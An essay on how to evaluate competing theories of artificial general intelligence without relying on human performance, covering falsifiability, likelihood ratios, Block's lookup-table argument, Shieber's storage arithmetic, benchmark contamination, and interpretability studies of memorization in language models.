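# Testing Theories of Artificial General Intelligence Without a Human Benchmark

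## What a design program claims and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to solve, or learn to solve, a very wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Unlike a chess program, a machine with general intelligence could learn chess and then learn something its makers had never thought about. The goal of building such a machine goes back to the 1950s. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, recount how early efforts such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project missed their goals, after which most researchers turned to narrower problems. The minority who kept the original goal adopted the name AGI to distinguish their work.

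A design program is a research effort committed to one kind of system as the route to general intelligence. Several such programs now compete, and it is hard to judge between them before any has plainly succeeded. Researchers usually compare a machine with a person, because humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. This comparison works less well for a non-brain-like design, one whose working principles do not come from the brain, even if its behavior resembles a person's.

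### Five programs

Symbolic AI, the oldest of the five, stores knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable account of its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Neural networks are webs of simple numerical units whose connection strengths change during training. Those who build scaled neural networks hold the scaling hypothesis, that larger networks with more data and computation will reach general intelligence. Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) reasons from its own experience and is designed to work without assuming that it has enough knowledge or time. Yann LeCun wants machines to learn world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change, and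 to use them for planning.

Two of these, neural networks and NARS, may look more brain-like than they are. Neural networks descend from a 1943 model of the neuron, but David Chapman, a former AI researcher, points out in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that later additions, including backpropagation (the procedure that adjusts the connections), were made for computational convenience. Neuroscientists meanwhile arrived at a much more complicated picture of real neurons. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang says an AGI would follow roughly the same principles as the human mind, but he means principles of thought and regards copying the brain's machinery as a separate project.

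The programs have different goals. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Shane Legg and Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of the resources used. By Wang's definition AIXI is not intelligent, since it has infinite resources and can try everything. One program could therefore reasonably count a result as progress when the other does not. The definition of general intelligence in terms of problems solved and learned is closer to Legg and Hutter's, because it concerns what a system can do and leaves open how it does it.

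### Three uses of a human benchmark

A human benchmark is human performance used as a goal, a pass mark or a unit of difficulty. People often treat these uses as the same, but they fail for different reasons.

Human performance fails as a goal when a machine's design differs from a person's. Wang sorts definitions of AI by what a machine must have in common with a person, describing both as sequences of percepts, internal states and actions. Brain modelers want all three to match. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, requires only the percepts and actions to match. Wang argues that even this is too strict for a general definition, because human behavior depends on human bodies and human history, and nobody would expect an extraterrestrial to pass. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both possible engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will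 reject good aircraft. Turing himself offered his game as a sufficient condition for thinking and conceded that a machine might think in some very different way.

Human performance fails as a pass mark when abilities are uneven. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls the standard of human-level performance across many tasks intuitive, but "anthropocentric and hard to quantify". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which Wang quotes, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine that does half of all jobs superbly and is useless at the rest would score 50%. A machine that does every job slightly below the acceptable standard would score zero, though it arguably has the wider range. A single pass mark is tolerable for people because many of their abilities tend to rise together, but there is no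 reason to expect the same of a machine built on other principles.

The unit of difficulty is the least visible of the three. Test designers commonly call a problem hard because few people solve it or because those who do need a long time. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard in this sense, but a pocket calculator with a long enough display does it at once. This scale stops working when a system surpasses people. AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go, and human results can't show which of two programs above that level is stronger. Human solving times are also unavailable for problems that no human has solved.

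### Sufficiency and necessity

Without the human benchmark, it matters more what exactly a program's supporters are claiming. A sufficiency claim holds that some system of a given kind, within stated resources, would be generally intelligent. A necessity claim holds that only systems of that kind can be. Write *K* for the kind and *G* for general intelligence:

- Sufficiency: there is an *x* such that *x* is *K* and *x* is *G*.
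- Necessity: for every *x*, if *x* is *G*, then *x* is *K*.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon claimed that physical symbol systems, roughly machines that store and process structures of symbols, are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any such system "of sufficient size can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence", as quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*.

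That last phrase lets a defender answer any failure of a symbolic program by saying that it was too small or badly organized. The same is true of every sufficiency claim without limits. One success would prove it, but no finite number of failures can refute it, because the next system might succeed. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made openness to refutation the mark of science, was troubled by statements of this form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Popper's own example was the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right manner at the right time and place, will summon the Devil. Nobody can refute this claim, because nobody can recite every possible sequence.

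By contrast, no number of intelligent symbol systems would prove the necessity claim that only symbol systems can be intelligent, but one counterexample would refute it. It can be hard to decide what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a neural network became generally intelligent. It would presumably run on a digital computer, which is a symbol-processing machine, so a defender of Newell and Simon could say that the network is a physical symbol system after all. But if everything a computer can run counts as a physical symbol system, the claim gives no guidance on what to build.

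Rival programs can each claim that their own design is sufficient for general intelligence without contradicting each other. Airplanes did not show that a flapping machine could never carry a passenger. If scaled networks reached general intelligence tomorrow, Wang's claim that adaptive reasoning can also reach it would be no more or less true, although work on it might lose funding. The success would refute only claims that networks could not do it or that some other design was the only way. Much of the hostility between programs comes from treating a bet on one design as proof that the others cannot work.

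Adding a limit makes a sufficiency claim refutable. No failed experiment can refute "Some neural network will be generally intelligent," but one could refute "A network with this architecture and this training method, using at most this much data and computation, will be generally intelligent." A deadline likewise makes a claim about what a design program will deliver refutable. A limit on resources alone makes a claim refutable in principle, because a machine with bounded memory can hold only finitely many computer programs. But there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, different programs just 1,000 bits long, which is too many to test, so in practice the claimant has to specify a method for building the system as well as a resource limit.

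AIXI shows the problem with a design that ignores limits on computing resources. Chapman judges mathematical results about AI by whether they are physically realizable. By his test, if an algorithm running on 10^100 processors would still be far from the answer after a trillion years, a proof that it eventually gets there may be fine mathematics but is not a result in AI. Legg and Hutter, as Wang quotes them, consider resource limits in the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They may be right about the definition, but a claim that a particular design is the way to build an intelligent machine still has to include those limits, whether in the definition or elsewhere.

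### How far a result should move anyone

Conclusive results are rare, and researchers have to decide what to work on without them. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of an inconclusive one. It is how much more probable a result is if a theory is true than if it is false, and it enters the calculation like this:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

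Suppose an observer gives a program's claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The program's latest system then passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the observer's probability rises to about 14%. If the probabilities were instead 0.5 and 0.01, the ratio would be 50, the odds would become 50 to 9, and the observer should move from 10% to about 85%. A supporter might well prefer the first test, since the system is more likely to pass it if the claim is true. But passing it is weak evidence, because the system would probably have passed even if the claim were false.

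Failing the easy test is more informative than failing the hard one, the reverse of the ranking for passes. Failing the easy test has a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which takes the observer from 10% to 2.7%. Failing the hard one has a ratio of 0.5/0.99, about 0.51, which lowers the 10% only to 5.3%. The easy test is therefore a decent way to catch a bad theory but a poor way to support a good one. At a prior of 10%, the chance of a pass on the hard test is only about 6%, so the observer should expect a failure.

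A program could get the same support from many easy passes if they were independent. Ten independent passes at 1.5 each multiply to about 58, slightly more than the single pass at 50. But if the answers to all ten tests had leaked into the training data, the passes would not be independent, and together they would provide little more support than one.

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. The probability of a pass if the theory is true depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are premises outside the theory, such as that the training run had no serious bug. The probability of a pass if the theory is false is even harder to estimate, because any rival theory could then be true, and incompatible theories may fit the same result equally well (philosophers call this underdetermination).

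Popperians deny that confirming instances make a theory more probable. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) presents Popper's view with the example that another white swan does not make "all swans are white" more probable. It repeats an argument from the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "all non-white things are non-swans", so if white swans support the first claim, a red pen must support it too, which seems absurd.

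Calculating the likelihood ratio answers this objection. Suppose that, if the swan theory is false, one non-white object in a billion is a swan. The probability that a randomly chosen non-white object is not a swan is then 1 if the theory is true and 0.999999999 if it is false. Finding a pen therefore supports the theory by about one part in a billion, which seems right for such a weak test. A better objection is that the 10% prior above was arbitrary. Still, the two camps give similar practical advice, since Popper also wanted tests that a false theory would be likely to fail.

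### Does theory have to come first?

Wang finds Popper's standard too strict for a different reason. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that no single case can verify or falsify knowledge as general as a scientific theory, and that people should adjust their confidence a little with each result. A theory must still make definite predictions. For example, the forecast that a share price will fall whenever it gets too high is always right but useless to an investor.

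Wang (2012), in *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, turns this attitude into three criteria for a theory of AI: correctness, concreteness and compactness. Wang and Goertzel explain that a theory should be correct according to what we know about human intelligence, concrete about how to build intelligent machines, and compact in structure and content. AIXI does very well on compactness and badly on concreteness. The scaling hypothesis is concrete about what to do next but explains less about why it should work. Wang expects such trade-offs. He writes in the same book that no objective procedure settles them and that a decisive test between theories of a complex domain is unlikely.

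Correctness is the awkward criterion for a design that isn't brain-like, because it appears to bring back the human benchmark. Wang would respond that a general theory should both describe the natural intelligence we can observe and prescribe how to build the artificial kind. Humans then serve as data for the theory, without implying that a machine should resemble them. This defense is coherent, but the evidence from humans is limited, because a theory could explain human reasoning very well and still be wrong about what else would work.

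Wang and Goertzel give a practical reason for insisting on a theory before building. They argue that every AGI project rests on some idea of what intelligence is, stated or not, and that any error in that idea will eventually show up in the system, where engineering can rarely repair it. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, on Popperian grounds. According to Velthoven and Marcus, he holds that AGI first needs a philosophical breakthrough, an account of how people create and criticize explanations. He compares hoping to build AGI without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

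This rests on an argument in Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* that nobody can write a specification for the thing that sets human brains apart, though programmers can for every other feature of their software. Suppose a programmer wants software that produces new explanations of dark matter, and defines success by a list of acceptable ones. Anything on the list is already known, so the software could meet the specification without creating anything. This is a sound objection to lists, but it does not seem enough to rule out testing by results, because a tester can often check an answer without having it beforehand. For example, a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that nobody had written before.

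Deutsch's position is essentially that nobody can build an AGI without first understanding how it works. One AGI whose makers could not explain it would refute that. Until then, treating AI progress as evidence neither for nor against the position means assuming that impressive systems are equally probable whether Deutsch is right or wrong. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so the past decade does not support his position either.

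The case for building and measuring rests largely on that decade. Bennett summarizes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" as the claim that general-purpose tools can learn any behavior, given enough computation, memory and data. Work in this spirit produced large language models and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. Wang and Goertzel complained in 2012 that mainstream AI showed little progress toward general-purpose systems, which would be hard to argue now. In Communications of the ACM's *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich says that experiments with deep networks have "far outpaced theoretical analysis". Theory might still make design more efficient. The physicist Adriano Barra complains in the same article that designers pick the sizes of network layers by trial and error, and he thinks a theory would save a good deal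 of electricity.

Symbolic AI shows the risk of starting with theory. According to Chapman, who worked in it, researchers went for decades without putting their explanations to demanding tests, and when they finally did, nearly all of the explanations proved false. The program collapsed around 1990. Chapman is equally critical of work that starts with measurement. A typical paper reports that some architecture got some percentage right on some task, which is a fact, but without a hypothesis it is not an experiment. Researchers can start with either theory or measurement and still never run a test that could prove them wrong.

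Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about AGI research in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Drawing on Herrmann and colleagues' *Position* (2024), a critique of experimental practice in machine learning, they object that researchers present exploratory work, which searches new territory for something worth testing, as confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis that already existed. They add that a goal as vague as AGI makes this problem worse, because readers cannot tell what the hypothesis was.

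Reporting only the best results can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose a striking score on a given benchmark has probability 0.5 if a program's theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. If the team named the benchmark in advance, a striking score has a ratio of 10. If the team instead tries twenty independent benchmarks and announces whichever went well, at least one striking score is almost certain if the theory is true, and has probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1.6, hardly better than the easy test above, and a reader who sees only the announcement cannot tell that it has dropped.

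Exploratory research is legitimate. Herrmann and colleagues want more of it, provided it aims at insight, and more research that is actually confirmatory rather than just labeled that way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its guiding goal with several specific goals. That may be wise for other reasons, but there is a simpler remedy for presenting exploratory work as confirmatory. A team can explore on whatever problems it likes, then write down the recipe, the budget and the score that would count as failure, and run the system on problems it has not yet tried.

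## Rival explanations that fit the same behavior

Suppose a team fixes its recipe, budget and failing score in advance, and its system then passes on fresh problems. The team may still not know why the system does well. A design program needs to know why in order to predict how the system will do on problems nobody has tried. But incompatible theories can fit all the available evidence, a problem called underdetermination.

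*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. In the example, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. All of their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 plus 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the past answers favor neither rule. Infinitely many rules like quus fit those answers but differ from addition on other sums.

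Quus makes definite predictions, so a single sum with larger numbers could refute it. Some theories, however, would fit any data. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, recalls a man in an online chatroom who said his friend had called an ambulance for chest pains. The paramedics had supposedly told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky had read that paramedics always take such callers to the hospital, so the story should have surprised him. Instead, he explained it by assuming that the paramedics knew what they were doing. The friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can explain every outcome equally well has no knowledge.

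The likelihood ratio measures how much this flexibility weakens the support a theory gets from a correct prediction. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, so a theory that fits ten outcomes equally well can give each a probability of only 0.1. If a rival gave 0.9 to the outcome that occurs, the likelihood ratio favors the rival by a factor of nine. Addition and quus both gave probability 1 to every past answer, so their ratio stays at 1 until someone tries numbers large enough for the two rules to give different answers.

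Both sides of the argument about AI can end up with theories that fit any result. Critics call large language models "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the objection as implying that such models must fail on truly new problems. That is a real prediction if the critic says beforehand what counts as new, but not if the critic reclassifies every success as recombination. A supporter who credits each success to general intelligence and blames each failure on a bad prompt makes the same mistake, though blaming a bad prompt or another auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct.

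### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argues, has no intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because the vocabulary and typing speed are finite. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might record what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) quotes an earlier sketch of the idea, from 1956, by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy.

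Block's target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His argument runs as follows:

1. If that capacity is enough for intelligence, then anything that has it is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

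The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every reply before the conversation began. If the machine makes a clever pun, whoever wrote it down deserves the credit. He compares the machine to a man whose chess looks brilliant until somebody learns that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

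Block's reasoning allows a machine to be intelligent even though people designed it. If it had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he argues, it would produce answers that nobody had put in, and those would be its own. He also rejects the idea that a mind has to work like a human one. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because they process information differently. His argument excludes only one kind of mechanism, so a design unlike the brain could use any other.

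Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve could reject the third premise and call the machine generally intelligent. The machine would meet that definition for exactly one hour, after which it could no longer respond. Even on that definition, the mechanism matters as evidence, because an observer who knew about the stored list would predict this failure, unlike one who had only read the transcript.

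Block considered the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed for 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 strings. He replied that he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, for which a logically possible counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to someone offering a definition, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know why an actual machine passed a test.

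### Shieber's arithmetic

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible and calculates whether it could physically exist. The machine is a lookup table, so it needs an entry for everything the judge might type. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies about 2^n plausible texts of n characters. Under physicists' limits on how much information a region of space can hold, the part of the universe that could affect us can store about 10^120 bits, which Shieber raises to 10^200 to be safe.

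| What the judge types | Entries needed | Storage too small to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 43 characters, about 9 words | 9 × 10^12 | A one-terabyte drive, 8 × 10^12 bits |
| 400 characters, about 80 words | 10^120 | The accessible universe |
| 670 characters, about 140 words | 10^202 | The universe as Shieber rounds it up |
| 4,000 characters, about 800 words | 10^1204 | That figure raised by another 1,000 orders of magnitude |

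The last three rows follow Shieber's numbers, and the first applies the same formula to a common disk. At 200 words a minute, 140 words take less than a minute to say. The lookup table has to branch only on the judge's words, so if the judge does half the talking, the conversation would need to last closer to a minute and a half, which is still far less than an hour.

The count covers every text a judge might type, but a real judge types only a few. Shieber addresses this by random sampling. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible inputs, and a judge draws *k* inputs at random. The probability that the system handles at least three quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 draws and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A system that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible inputs, including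 some the judge never tried.

Even half of 10^202 answers is more than the universe can store, so a system that passes cannot contain a separate answer for each input. Any compact system that passes must therefore generalize, in the minimal sense that it uses the same stored material to answer many different inputs, most of which nobody anticipated.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument. The storage limit rules out a complete table, but not compact mechanisms that few people would call intelligent. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by reacting to key words. Any remark containing "father" could trigger a stock question about the user's father, so one short rule covered an unlimited number of sentences. Block suggests that a modest table combined with many such tricks might converse about as well as most people do. He also imagines a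 computer that calculates the motion of every particle in a person's body and so reproduces what that person would say. Although this computer looks nothing up, Block doubts that it would be intelligent. Others would say that it plainly was, and calculating storage requirements can't settle that disagreement.

The sampling argument also assumes that the judge draws inputs at random from everything anyone could type. Real judges ask the kinds of questions people usually ask, and training text is full of those. If every judge chose from the same million questions, a table with a million entries would pass. The arithmetic therefore barely applies to a benchmark with a few thousand published questions. Shieber adds that a transcript is proof only to the person who asked the questions, because an onlooker cannot tell whether they were really unplanned. He calls a demonstration that fails this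 condition a "cooked demo".

### Judging machines as we judge people

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current large language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", not by looking inside their heads. They want the same standard for machines, and they think evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive. Johnson reports that they arrange the evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert results such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. On conversation,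 Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that inferring general intelligence from correct answers is invalid. General intelligence would produce correct answers, but so could other processes, so the inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, someone can pass a test either by understanding the subject or by having the answer key.

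Roitblat is right as a matter of deductive logic, but the same objection would apply to nearly every inference in science. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the correct answers would be under each rival explanation, and those probabilities can differ greatly between people and machines. Suppose an exam's questions and answers are public. A capable candidate who hasn't memorized the answers passes with probability 0.9, an incapable one with probability 0.01, and anyone who has memorized them with probability 0.95. Let the chance that a human candidate has memorized them be 1%. A pass then has probability 0.90 if the person is capable and 0.019 if not, a likelihood ratio of about 46, which is strong evidence that the person is capable. For a model trained on much of the web, let the chance of memorization be 90%. The two probabilities become 0.945 and 0.856, and the ratio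 falls to 1.1, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model is capable.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the comments at Daily Nous. He says a glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. He therefore denies that it is biased to want more evidence from a computer than from a person. He also says that no performance, however good, would persuade him by itself, because a lookup table could in principle match it. This second claim is harder to accept. In the example above, the model's pass was weak evidence because the answers might have leaked. With questions that could not have leaked, the ratio is 90 for both candidates, whatever they are made of. Any remaining doubt about the model would have to come from another specific rival explanation, such as that it relies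 on a large collection of tricks.

Roitblat proposes a rival explanation for success on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few colored grids transformed by an unstated rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. A company could generate every grid pattern that fits the puzzles' constraints, pay people to label each with its possible transformations, and have a model report the labels, so that people would have done all the reasoning. Shieber's arithmetic counts against labeling every grid. A grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns with ten colors, which allows 10^900 colorings, and even if only one in 10^700 looked sensible to a person, there would be 10^200 to label. A more modest version, in which people list common transformations and a program tries them on each new grid, is feasible. Such a program would generalize across grids but fail on any transformation missing from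 its list, so a tester could expose it with a new kind of transformation.

Chen and colleagues are therefore right that behavior can support a claim of general intelligence, and that unfamiliar machinery is not in itself an objection to such a claim. But the comparison with people relies on much background knowledge about how people reach their answers, and researchers would have to find out how a new design reaches its own.

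### Simplicity

One way to choose between theories that fit the same data is to prefer the simpler one. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, makes this preference precise. It treats each theory as a program for a fixed general-purpose computer and gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. An observer discards programs that contradict the data and compares the weights of the rest. AIXI uses this weighting to favor simpler accounts.

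Suppose a program for addition takes 100 bits, and quus takes 130 because it must also store the number 57, the answer 5 and an instruction for when to switch. Both fit every sum so far. Their weights are 2^−100 and 2^−130, so addition's weight is 2^30, or about a billion, times greater. A lookup table for the same sums has a far lower weight because it needs 57 × 57 = 3,249 answers at seven bits each, or nearly 23,000 bits. The table also grows with every new sum, while the addition program stays the same length.

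The factor of a billion depends on the choice of computer. On a machine with quus built in, addition might be the longer program. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which makes little difference once there is enough data, but that number could easily exceed the 30 bits that decided this example. The exact weights are also impossible to compute in general, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever produce an output. In principle the prior covers even unconceived alternatives, meaning serious rivals that nobody has thought of yet, but anyone applying it can compare only the theories on hand.

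The shortest program that reproduces a machine's behavior may not be the one that caused it. Multiplication has a short program, but a child who instantly answers "56" to seven times eight is probably remembering a table. An observer who applied a simplicity prior to the child's answers would get the mechanism wrong. Gradient-based training does not search for the shortest program, so what training tends to produce is better evidence of how a neural network works than program length is. Simplicity is a good reason to ignore arbitrary rules like quus, but a much weaker reason to choose between recall and calculation when both are realistic explanations.

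### Cost and unfamiliar cases

Two mechanisms that give the same answers may need very different resources. Roitblat discusses a checkerboard with two opposite corner squares cut off, and the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One program could try every arrangement and report that none works. Another could reach the same answer by noting that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the two missing squares were the same color, leaving unequal numbers of red and black squares. An intact eight-by-eight board has about 13 million domino coverings and a ten-by-ten board about 259 billion, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as boards grow, while counting colors stays easy. A tester can keep the rule fixed, enlarge the problem and chart how the required computation grows, without needing any human scores.

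Barman and colleagues apply a similar test to addition. Longer numbers change the size of the problem but not the rule, so a model that has learned the rule should keep applying it. The models they tested added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training and collapsed beyond that length. The team examined six remedies from earlier research, and many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. The researchers expect a system that follows the rule to decline gradually as its memory or precision runs short, so they take a sudden failure as a sign that the models learned regularities tied to the training range.

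The models' abrupt failure on additions longer than those in their training examples is reasonable evidence that they recall answers instead of following the rule, but it does not prove it. An eight-digit pocket calculator follows the rule for addition and still fails abruptly at nine digits. The recall theory is better supported than a general limit on memory because it predicts that failures would begin where the training examples stopped, and a memory limit does not. The result applies only to the models tested, and a larger or differently trained network could behave differently.

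Barman and colleagues think that success would also be inconclusive. If a model handles inputs twice as long as those it was trained on, its record is still finite, and some quus-like rule with a later cutoff fits it. That is correct, but it is no more worrying for AI than for physics, where every law also rests on finitely many observations. Training gives a specific reason to suspect a cutoff at the edge of the training data. If a model succeeds well beyond that edge, it rules out a cutoff there, and the only thing favoring later cutoffs is that nobody has refuted them yet.

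In practice, it is hard to design tests that are far enough from a model's training distribution. Barman and colleagues warn that many tests described as outside the distribution are actually close to it, and they cite work in which small models withstood slight changes but failed sharply under larger ones. A correct solution to an open mathematical problem is useful here because the model had no published answer to memorize.

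### Looking inside

Block's chess player would fool anyone who saw only his moves, but an observer in the room could catch him at once. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, can go beyond observation by removing the parts of a network that one explanation depends on and checking whether the behavior continues.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, did this with word-for-word recitation. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and mainly a version with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), reproduced the next 32 exactly. They chose 64 memorized passages and, for comparison, 64 passages from the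 training data that the model did not recite. They estimated how much each parameter had helped the model learn the memorized passages, then set the highest-scoring parameters to zero.

Zeroing the parameters labeled "top-0.0002" nearly eliminated recitation, even when they were chosen using scores from as early as step 2,000 of training. With scores from later in training, zeroing a tenth of that share was enough. The smaller removals changed the model's prediction error on the comparison passages by less than 0.1. A rise of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. Only the largest removals broke the model in general. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, one of the components that carry information between positions in a text, could also stop the recitation.

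A model that predicted ordinary text by reciting it should have lost both abilities together, so the result is good evidence that the two depend on partly different mechanisms in these models. The team's first ranking did not separate them, because it mostly selected the parameters that represent the input tokens, and removing those damaged both recitation and ordinary prediction. The team decided to exclude these parameters after seeing the data, although the same approach worked in other Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Predicting ordinary text is also very different from solving unfamiliar problems, and Eichin and colleagues did not establish what else the removals affected.

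An earlier experiment compared recitation with more demanding tasks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model into components and ranked them by how sharply the model's average error changes along each one. At one layer, the bottom half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Removing low-ranked components suppressed recitation but left general logical reasoning and answering from a supplied document largely intact. It also consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts.

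The damage to arithmetic is a reason not to divide everything a model does into memorizing and computing. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized, narrowly used parts of the network, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. A procedure could be narrow in this way and still give correct answers to sums that nobody had written down. The survival of logical reasoning tells us more about the parrot theory. If the model had passed the logic tests by reciting stored passages, suppressing recitation should have lowered its scores. A critic who still favors recall now has to identify another form of it that the edit missed.

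## What brains and evolution can tell us about other designs

Examining a neural network's internals can show how it gets its answers, but not whether a machine of that kind could ever be generally intelligent. People on all sides of that question look to the human brain. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, contains a little under 10^11 neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts. Over its first twenty years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as an average American home uses in about four months.

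If thinking is a physical process, which few people in AI dispute, the brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible at the brain's size and power use. Any argument that no physical system could have general intelligence, or that such a system would need a power station, must therefore contain a mistake. The brain also proves that some arrangement of neurons is sufficient for general intelligence within those limits of size and power.

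The fact that humans think with brains is little help in deciding whether other designs could be generally intelligent. We would expect it if only brain-like systems could be generally intelligent, but also if a thousand other kinds of system would work, because evolution had to build with cells. Both theories give the observation a probability close to 1, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. The observation therefore supports neither the people who conclude that engineers should copy the brain nor those who conclude that the brain is one design among many. The brain's 20 watts is also only the power needed to run it, and doesn't account for the billions of years evolution took to find the design.

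### The evolutionary argument

Evolution has no foresight and engineers do, so perhaps engineers can repeat its success much faster. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued along these lines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not extremely hard for evolution.
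3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Accepting premise 3 requires some optimism about engineers. The evidence for that optimism has to come from outside evolution, and anyone optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary argument.

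Engineers could try rerunning evolution on a computer instead of relying on their own ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total. A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Engineers could take shortcuts, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the shortcuts would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

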